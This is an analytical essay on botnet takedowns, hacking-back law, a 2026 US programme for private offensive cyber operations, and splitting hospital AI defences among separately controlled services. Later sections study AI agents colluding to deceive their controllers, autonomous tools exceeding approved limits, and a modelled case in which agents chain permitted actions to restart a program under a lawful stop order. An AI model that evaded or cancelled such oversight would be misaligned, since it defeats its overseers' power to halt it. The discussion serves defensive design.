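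The power to change software on other people's computers can cost very little. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia found one of the command servers for the PlugX malware, Courthouse News reported. The hackers had abandoned the server's internet address, and Sekoia took it over for seven dollars. About 2.5 million different addresses contacted it in the next six months. Sekoia could have ordered the malware on all those machines to delete itself, but it let each country's authorities decide whether to clean up the machines on their own territory. This was a sensible division of power, though it depended on Sekoia's restraint.

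The FBI tested the delete command before using it, and the Justice Department reported that the command did not collect the contents of infected computers or affect their legitimate functions. Nine warrants covered about 4,258 American computers and networks. The court approved the operation in August 2024 but let the government delay public disclosure until January, according to The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers*. If the command had damaged a hospital's computer in September, the hospital's technicians could have spent months looking for the cause without knowing about the operation.

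### How quickly the networks return

| Target | Immediate effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Rustock, March 2011 | Spam worldwide fell by about a third | No return |
| Trickbot, October 2020 | Microsoft disabled 120 of 128 known servers | Again the most widespread malware in Check Point's ranking by February 2021 |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Police controlled the whole botnet | Returned in November 2021 |
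| Volt Typhoon's routers, winter 2023–24 | FBI cleared hundreds of routers | Security researchers saw the network rebuilding within a year |
| Lumma, a password-stealing program, May 2025 | Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 domains | Near its usual level by July, according to Trend Micro |

Emotet's operators rebuilt it using machines that Trickbot had infected, so the incomplete takedown of Trickbot partly undid the takedown of Emotet. Rustock probably stayed down in part because it relied on a few fixed servers, which Microsoft seized together. Later botnet operators learned to keep spare servers and domains.

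The best measurements come from seizures of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Vu and colleagues studied two waves of these seizures that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40% for six weeks at most, and the second had little effect.

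A 30% cut that lasts six weeks prevents about 3.5% of a year's attacks. To keep attacks down all year, police would have to run the operation about nine times with equal success. Few investigators have time for that, which is one reason companies want to do more themselves and AI looks attractive for the work.

### Should victims be allowed to hack back?

Hacking back is when the victim of an attack, or a company acting for the victim, breaks into the attacker's systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, bans unauthorised access to computers and makes no exception for self-defence. State and foreign laws have similar bans, and an innocent person whose computer is broken into can sue for damages.

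A company may do much more on its own network. It can block traffic, set traps for intruders and record what they do. The boundary is sometimes hard to judge. Raghavan and colleagues cite the canary token, a hidden tripwire in a file that reports who opened it. The token is legal while the file stays on the company's network, but could break the law if it keeps reporting from a thief's computer.

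They also imagine an email company that finds a flaw in a ransomware gang's tools and could use it to send victims their decryption keys. Its staff could go to prison for doing so. This is a strong case for changing the law, because the benefit would be large and the victims would surely agree.

In 2017 Tom Graves, then a Republican congressman, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Congress never passed. It would have given victims a defence against prosecution, but not against civil lawsuits, if they left their own network to identify an attacker, disrupt a continuing attack or monitor the attacker's behaviour. They would have had to notify the FBI first and avoid destroying information on other people's computers.

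A newer bill, proposed by Representative David Schweikert, would revive letters of marque, the licences with which governments once let private ships attack enemy vessels. *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026) describes how the president could license private parties to seize people and property abroad that he decided belonged to a criminal enterprise involved in cybercrime. Captains usually had to take a captured ship to a prize court before selling it, which gave the court a chance to return it. A court would not have the same chance if a company had already wiped a server.

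Supporters of hacking back argue that the police cannot cope with cybercrime. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) cites estimates that Americans lose more than $20 billion a year to it, and some large companies have intelligence on criminals that rivals a government's. But a shortage of police does not make a victim a good judge of its own case. Governments could instead hire those companies, share their intelligence or pay for more investigators.

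Attribution (working out who is behind an attack) has improved, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, but attackers still hide behind other people's computers. If a company identifies 1,000 servers as hostile, is right 95% of the time and disables them all, it will disable 50 innocent ones. Even a correctly identified server may belong to a bystander. If criminals are routing their attack through a hospital's radiology server, a company that disables that server also disables the radiology department.

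Retaliation is another danger. When the FBI took over a botnet run by the Chinese group Flax Typhoon in 2024, the hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic, but stopped once they realised whom they were attacking. A software company has no such protection, and a foreign government might mistake its operation for an official one.

### What American companies may do now

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that President Trump signed on 12 August, creates a programme in which vetted American companies can propose two kinds of operation against foreign criminal groups. Surveillance operations secretly break into systems to collect information. Effects operations disrupt, damage or destroy systems or data. The memorandum does not legalise independent hacking back.

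A director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must both review each operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. This resembles the two-key rule and should catch some mistakes. But both directors work for the executive branch, so they are a weak check on a president who wants to misuse the programme. The memorandum requires a judge's approval only where other law does, for example in some operations directed at Americans.

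A company that unintentionally targets an American, or a computer in the United States, must stop and report it. The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) calls this limit on approval a hard boundary. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) is more cautious, because the memorandum does not rule out approval by someone more senior. An unpublished annex may settle the point.

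The definition of a target is also loose. The text excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, although CSIS writes that companies may not go after groups associated with a state. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence proves otherwise. A gang that takes some of its orders from Russian intelligence could therefore be a lawful target, even though attacking this kind of group is most likely to provoke a government.

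The memorandum defines the companies as authorised to carry out the operations, but Mayer Brown points to another passage that refers to operations by the two departments' own personnel. So the companies might only find targets and build tools.

The legal basis is also untested. The anti-hacking law exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has directly decided whether this protects a private contractor. The memorandum offers no protection from lawsuits by bystanders, according to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026). The departments may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it would lose if it broke its contract. The bond is very small compared with the damage from a serious mistake, and the memorandum does not direct the money to those harmed.

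These risks may determine who joins. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects that executives at companies large enough to make a difference will stay away. Smaller firms that specialise in hacking have more to gain. Before the memorandum, Ron Deibert, director of Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, warned that private operations would complicate oversight and empower a corrupt industry (Citizen Lab, *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare*, 2026). Government fees for each operation could make this worse, because they give companies a reason to propose more operations.

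The two directors had until 11 October to set the programme's operating procedures. On 15 October, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved how to pay or protect the companies. *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes a separate proposal from the Senate Armed Services Committee for a pilot in which contractors would break into foreign systems for the military's Cyber Command, but only government personnel would cause any damage.

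### Can judges keep up with AI?

An AI could trace command servers, draft the legal papers, write the removal code and start again when the botnet returns. The memorandum encourages automation wherever appropriate. Crowell & Moring warn that autonomous tools will act faster than humans can oversee them and could exceed the approved limits. Cooper and Chertoff add that an agent that bypasses those limits would be acting outside government supervision, so the company could lose any legal protection it had.

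An agent can act outside its owner's network without anyone intending it. Raghavan and colleagues describe an agent that has permission to probe its owner's network and reaches a compromised machine there. If it follows the attacker's connection out of the network, it may start probing a stranger's server. A court order cannot prevent this unless something in the network also blocks the agent.

The number of applications alone might not overwhelm the courts. If AI led to 50,000 applications a year and a judge spent two hours on each, the work would occupy about 55 judges full-time. The United States has roughly 550 full-time federal magistrate judges, so the workload would be heavy but not impossible. Judges would more likely come under pressure to approve fewer, broader orders. The PlugX warrants covered an average of about 470 computers or networks each, and the 2016 rule sets no maximum.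 A removal command that damaged one machine in 10,000 would probably damage none in an operation of PlugX's size, but about 1,000 if it were sent to ten million machines.

Court approval works best against misuse. A judge can refuse an application to disable a newspaper's website, and the court filings leave a record that others can examine later. Court approval protects less well against failure, because a judge cannot easily tell whether code will work or whether a company's servers can handle four million names. It also does not help much against capture, because an intruder who takes over a sinkhole can use it without going to court.

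Judges could get better information from outside experts. The secret surveillance court has been able to call on a panel of them since 2015, and a similar panel could test removal code and argue for the absent owners. For large operations, a judge could approve the first 100 machines and require a report on the results before allowing more. Each order could specify the exact code, expire within weeks and set a date for telling the owners. A legitimate company like No-IP should get a hearing before it loses its domains, unless there is evidence that it would warn the criminals.

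Some attacks move too fast to wait for a warrant. In the PlugX case, eleven months passed between Sekoia's discovery and the first American warrant. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) proposes that governments authorise narrow, reversible measures in advance. Companies could then take these measures at once on systems they control, for example by suspending a hijacked AI agent. Entering anyone else's system would still need government authorisation. An internet provider could cut an infected router's link to its command server within seconds, while the FBI asked a judge for permission to change the router itself.

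## Can separately controlled services defend as well as one integrated system?

A hospital group could have different controllers handle different steps of its defence, much as the internet provider and the FBI would divide the work on an infected router. Or it could give one AI the authority to carry out every step.

### One attack, two designs

Suppose a group of six hospitals has 12,000 computers. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an intruder logs in to a radiology workstation with a stolen password. Forty-five minutes later, the intruder starts ransomware on 12 machines at one hospital, and each machine encrypts 1,000 files a minute. These numbers and the response times below are illustrative.

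In the integrated design, one AI reads all the group's data, controls every machine and account, manages the backups and keeps the logs. It takes ten seconds to recognise the encryption, five to choose a response and one to disconnect the machines. The hospital loses about 3,200 files.

In the divided design, five services do the same work:

| Service and controller | Permissions | Time used | Worst act if captured |
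|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (a security company) | Read activity on every computer | 10 seconds | Leak what it reads, or stay silent during an attack |
| Recommend (a second company) | Receive alerts without patient records, and choose from a fixed list of responses | 5 seconds | Recommend isolating healthy machines or ignoring infected ones |
| Isolate (each hospital's network team) | Disconnect up to 20 machines for 15 minutes; more needs two of three approvers | 1 second | Disconnect 20 machines, repeatedly if nobody steps in |
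| Restore (a recovery team) | Copy backups onto disconnected machines, but not delete backups | Hours | Put infected copies on the machines it restores |
| Audit (an outside firm) | Keep its own copies of all logs | Works in parallel | Leak the logs, or hide another service's abuse |
| Integrated system, for comparison | All of these, without the limits | 16 seconds, then hours to restore | Wipe 12,000 computers, delete the backups and erase the logs |

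If each of the two hand-offs between services takes a second, the divided design disconnects the machines after 18 seconds and loses 3,600 files. Losing 400 more files than the integrated system is worthwhile because the divided design has a smaller worst case. If an intruder captured the integrated system and wiped everything, technicians rebuilding 200 computers a day would need 60 days, assuming a backup survived.

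The divided design does much worse if the ransomware starts on 60 machines at once. The integrated system still disconnects them all in 16 seconds, and the hospital loses 16,000 files. The isolation service can disconnect only 20 without approval. The other 40 keep encrypting files until two of three approvers respond, which takes about eight minutes under the earlier quorum assumptions. The hospital then loses about 338,000 files, 21 times as many. Nearly all of that loss comes from waiting for people rather than from passing messages between services.

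The 15-minute block on changing files, suggested earlier for a single server, would remove most of the wait. If the isolation service could apply it without approval to up to 200 machines, the 60 machines would lose 18,000 files, close to the integrated system's result. An intruder who took over the service could stop nurses on 200 machines from saving their notes, which is worse than before but far better than losing every computer.

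### How much time attackers leave

One way security companies measure an attacker's speed is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports slower attacks. In its cases, attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Windows service that controls logins, and victims took a median of three days to detect the attack. Most of these victims had fewer than 1,000 employees. The cases end in October 2025, so they don't include the AI-assisted attacks of 2026.

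One of those attacks hit at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, relays CrowdStrike's account of an AI agent that changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages logins. In another case, attackers planted back doors on three of an internet provider's servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Taking over a whole organisation still takes longer, but Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, describes an attack in which weeks of work took less than a day.

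| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Integrated system disconnects 12 machines | 16 seconds |
| Divided services disconnect 12 machines | 18 seconds |
| Fastest breakout in 2025 | 27 seconds |
| AI agent changes tactics after a block | 29 seconds |
| Two of three people approve an action | About 8 minutes |
| AI-assisted attack plants back doors on three servers | 13 minutes |
| Average breakout in 2025 | 29 minutes |
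| Median time to go after Active Directory | 3.4 hours |

The defenders' times start from the first visible sign of encryption, which makes both designs look faster than they are. An intruder with a valid password may go unnoticed for hours. When detection takes that long, two seconds of hand-offs between services make no practical difference, and better detection would help much more than merging the services.

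Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that when criminals break in and pass their access to a second group, the median time to the hand-off is now 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the investigations. The second group still has to carry out its attack, so defenders usually have longer than 22 seconds.

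People can therefore approve a response to an average intrusion in time if they are on duty, but Sophos found that attackers deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours. The first response to the fastest attacks has to be automatic, whether the defense is one integrated system or several separately controlled services.

Supporters of a single system argue that it will still outperform separate services because it can observe, decide and act in one continuous loop, while separate services have to pass messages to each other. It can also respond consistently at all six hospitals. The Argentine attack partly answers this argument. The attacker split the work between two agents, a "Supervisor" that chose each task and an "Executor" that carried it out, and the attack still wasn't slow. But both agents served the same attacker and had no reason to check each other, whereas the hospital services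 have to check requests because any of them might be compromised. The argument for a single system is therefore strongest when these checks are slow.

### What division cost OpenSSH

OpenSSH, a widely used program that lets administrators log in to remote computers, provides some measurements of the overhead of such checks. It used to run entirely with superuser privileges, which give full control of a machine, so a bug in almost any part of it could let an outsider take over. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the program into two parts.

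An unprivileged process now handles all network traffic, including anything an attacker sends, and before login it cannot read the computer's files. For tasks that require privilege, such as checking a password, it sends a request to a small privileged process called the monitor. The monitor accepts only requests that make sense at that stage of the login and shuts down if it receives any other. It signs messages with the computer's secret key on request, but never sends the key to the unprivileged process.

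The split removed privileges from 75% of OpenSSH's own code, or 67.7% of the code when outside libraries are counted. It required changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines, or 2%, and adding about 3,000. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and sending a ten-megabyte file took 4.243 seconds instead of 4.229. Both differences are smaller than the normal variation between runs.

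Provos and colleagues also examined five known security flaws and concluded that the split would have kept attackers from gaining superuser privileges through any of them. Some of these flaws were discovered only after the team had built the new version. One was in an outside compression library, so a review of OpenSSH's own code would not have found it.

This is good evidence only that one kind of division can add little overhead. Both processes run on one computer under one administrator, so the split limits how much an attacker can take over through a bug but does nothing about misuse by the administrator. The monitor's checks also have definite answers, such as whether a password is right. A hospital's isolation service can check a limit of 20 machines just as mechanically, but it can't as easily check whether a burst of activity is ransomware or a backup job.

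### Would separate AI systems collude?

Checks between AI services would be worthless if the services conspired to deceive their controllers. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile. It becomes easier when there are few systems, when they have similar histories and goals, when the plan works even if some refuse to join, when they meet repeatedly and can watch each other's actions, and when they all know that these conditions hold. Designers can reverse each condition by using many different systems, giving each system only the information its task needs, and running fixed copies that remember nothing from one problem to the next.

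In Drexler's design, several systems propose answers while others look for faults, so that any one critic can expose a deception. As with monitors, extra critics add little if they are copies that always make the same choices.

Some writers worry that superintelligent systems would infer that similar systems exist and cooperate with them without communicating. Drexler replies that such systems would also infer that different systems exist, including some assigned to detect deception, and would conclude that colluding was risky.

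The argument is persuasive for the systems Drexler had in mind, which only answer questions. A defensive service, however, has to remember last week's alerts to recognise a slow intrusion, deals with the same few services every day, and can see what they do through shared logs. Drexler lists these conditions as helpful to collusion. A service can also do harm without colluding. If the observer doesn't report an attack, the recommender has no alert to question. The audit service should therefore collect some data directly from the computers instead of relying on the observer's reports.

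The recommender is the easiest part to build in the way Drexler suggests. The hospital could ask models from several companies to propose a response, have other models criticise it, and start each model afresh for every incident. This would take a few more seconds, so it suits decisions about restoring systems better than decisions about the first block.

### Can the market supply separate services?

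Drexler treats the ownership of AI systems, the integration of their tools and the division of their tasks as only loosely connected. One company could run many narrow services, or many companies could cooperate on a broad one. Control of AI services can therefore be centralised or decentralised.

A hospital therefore has no technical need to buy an integrated defender. But Drexler also warns that if AI speeds up AI research, a company with its own rapidly improving tools could get far ahead of its competitors. The hospital might then have one excellent supplier and several poor ones. It could still divide the permissions among copies of the leader's model, which would limit what an attacker could do with one stolen password, but it would have little protection against a flaw in the model or a dishonest supplier.

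### When separate permissions add up

Services can also defeat a safeguard without colluding. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, examine an imaginary computing centre that five AI agents operate. The government has lawfully ordered a dangerous AI program to stop. Because of an emergency, four offices have each approved one extra power for the agents, and each power seems reasonable by itself. Two sequences of permitted actions start the program again:

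- **By copying:** The scheduling agent labels the program critical and creates a standby copy. The stop order covers only the copies that existed when the government issued it. The continuity agent, which keeps critical work running, then starts the new copy.
- **By flagging:** The planning agent labels the program critical. The cyber-defence agent flags the official who gave the order as missing from an emergency list, which cancels the order, and the continuity agent restarts the program.

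No agent can do this alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can. A reviewer who checks the agents one at a time from the normal starting point therefore finds nothing wrong. Similarly, no emergency power is dangerous alone, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations of these powers allow a restart.

Sahoo and Shenk point out that agents with divided permissions can together do whatever one agent with all the permissions could. Dividing permissions starts to help when a rule depends on who is acting, for example when an agent cannot act on a label it created itself. Even then, the rule only raises the number of agents needed to do the same thing.

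The same thing could happen at the hospital by accident. The isolation service disconnects an infected image server. The restoration service, which must keep images available, then starts a standby copy that the isolation order didn't cover. The copy is infected too, so the encryption resumes even though every service has followed its rules.

In the model, independent monitoring and a separate login let officials see the restarted program and stop it again, but the continuity agent could still restart it. The reliable remedy was to restrict restarts with a stop order that covered every copy and that the agents could not cancel. An agent that could not check the list of stop orders was not allowed to restart anything. At the hospital, that rule could leave surgeons without their images while the network was down, so staff would need another way to view the most urgent ones.

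Sahoo and Shenk worked out these results by hand for one invented system. The results prove that separate approvals can combine badly, but not that this happens often. A hospital could do a similar check by listing its services' permissions and working out what each pair of services could do together. With five services, there are only ten pairs to check, and ten groups of three.

### Who coordinates, and who sees everything?

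Separate services need some coordination, and a coordinator can turn back into the single system they replaced. If it can give the isolation service any order and raise that service's limits, an intruder who captures the coordinator also controls isolation. OpenSSH's monitor suggests a way to avoid this. Each service should accept only a short list of requests and check them against limits that the coordinator cannot change. If the coordinator requests 500 disconnections and the limit is 20, the isolation service makes 20 and sends the rest to the approvers.

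Someone also has to understand the whole attack. In 2001, several agencies each had some of the information about two hijackers, but nobody was responsible for combining it. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents. An observer with a narrow view may miss an attack that spans several agents, while one with a broad view can trace more of the attack but concentrates sensitive information and control.

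The hospital's observer has a broad view, so it could still leak data when control is divided, but it can't act on what it reads. A named incident manager on call could be responsible for each attack from beginning to end and have the right to an answer from every service, but would not need the power to wipe a computer.

The integrated system keeps an advantage when a good response needs several large actions at once. Suppose the intruder has taken over the login server that all six hospitals share. The best response might be to shut down the server, switch every ward to emergency accounts and block the link between hospitals, all within a minute. Separate services could do this only if their controllers had agreed on the plan and practised it. They would probably be slower against an attack that nobody had planned for.

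### Making the division last

Permissions that expire keep emergency powers from accumulating. During an attack, the hospital might raise the isolation limit to 500 machines for four hours. If the limit didn't come back down afterwards, the next intruder could use it, just as Ronin's attackers used an old signing permission that was still active. Someone other than the permission's user should have to approve any renewal, and old labels such as "trusted device" should expire too. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, a warning flag left over from a routine audit reduced the number of agents needed for the second route from three to two.

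But expiry is weak protection during the emergency. When Sahoo and Shenk added expiring roles as the only safeguard, both routes stayed open. Four hours is also long enough for 18 attacks as fast as the one on the internet provider. The higher limit therefore needs its own restrictions, such as applying at only one hospital.

Making the first actions reversible speeds up defense more than any other safeguard, because it removes the reason to wait. But these actions delay an intruder only briefly. The Argentine attacker's agent needed 29 seconds to try another route, so blocking one server for 15 minutes may just send the intruder to the next one. The first response should also suspend the account the intruder is using, which is equally easy to undo.

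Using different suppliers matters most where one service is supposed to limit another. If the observer and the auditor run on the same AI model, they may overlook the same attack. If all six hospitals use the same isolation product, one flaw could let an intruder disconnect 20 machines at each, 120 in total, and perhaps remove the limit. Using two products would keep one flaw from affecting every hospital.

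The recovery team needs the strictest separation, because ransomware gangs now try to destroy their victims' means of recovery. Kutscher reports that they attack backups, login services and the consoles that manage virtual machines, and delete backups from cloud storage. The report advises organisations to keep backups outside the main login system, in storage that nobody can alter.

Sahoo and Shenk count a recovery route as independent only if the agents it is meant to correct cannot change, block, impersonate or revoke any part of it, including its logins, network connection, power, staff and supplier. A recovery team that signs in through the hospital's ordinary login server would not qualify.

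The team also needs old backups, because intruders in Kutscher's data went undetected for a median of 14 days. In about half of cases, a two-week-old backup could already contain a back door. The auditor needs logs that go back further, because some spies stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. But Sophos found firewalls that kept their logs for only seven days by default, and sometimes for 24 hours.

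Many organisations could not staff five separate controllers. More than half of those that Sophos helped had 250 employees or fewer. A clinic of that size could buy an integrated defender from one company and pay another to hold its backups, with no passwords shared between the two. Anyone who took control of the defender could still leak the clinic's records or wrongly shut down its systems, but could not destroy the backups.
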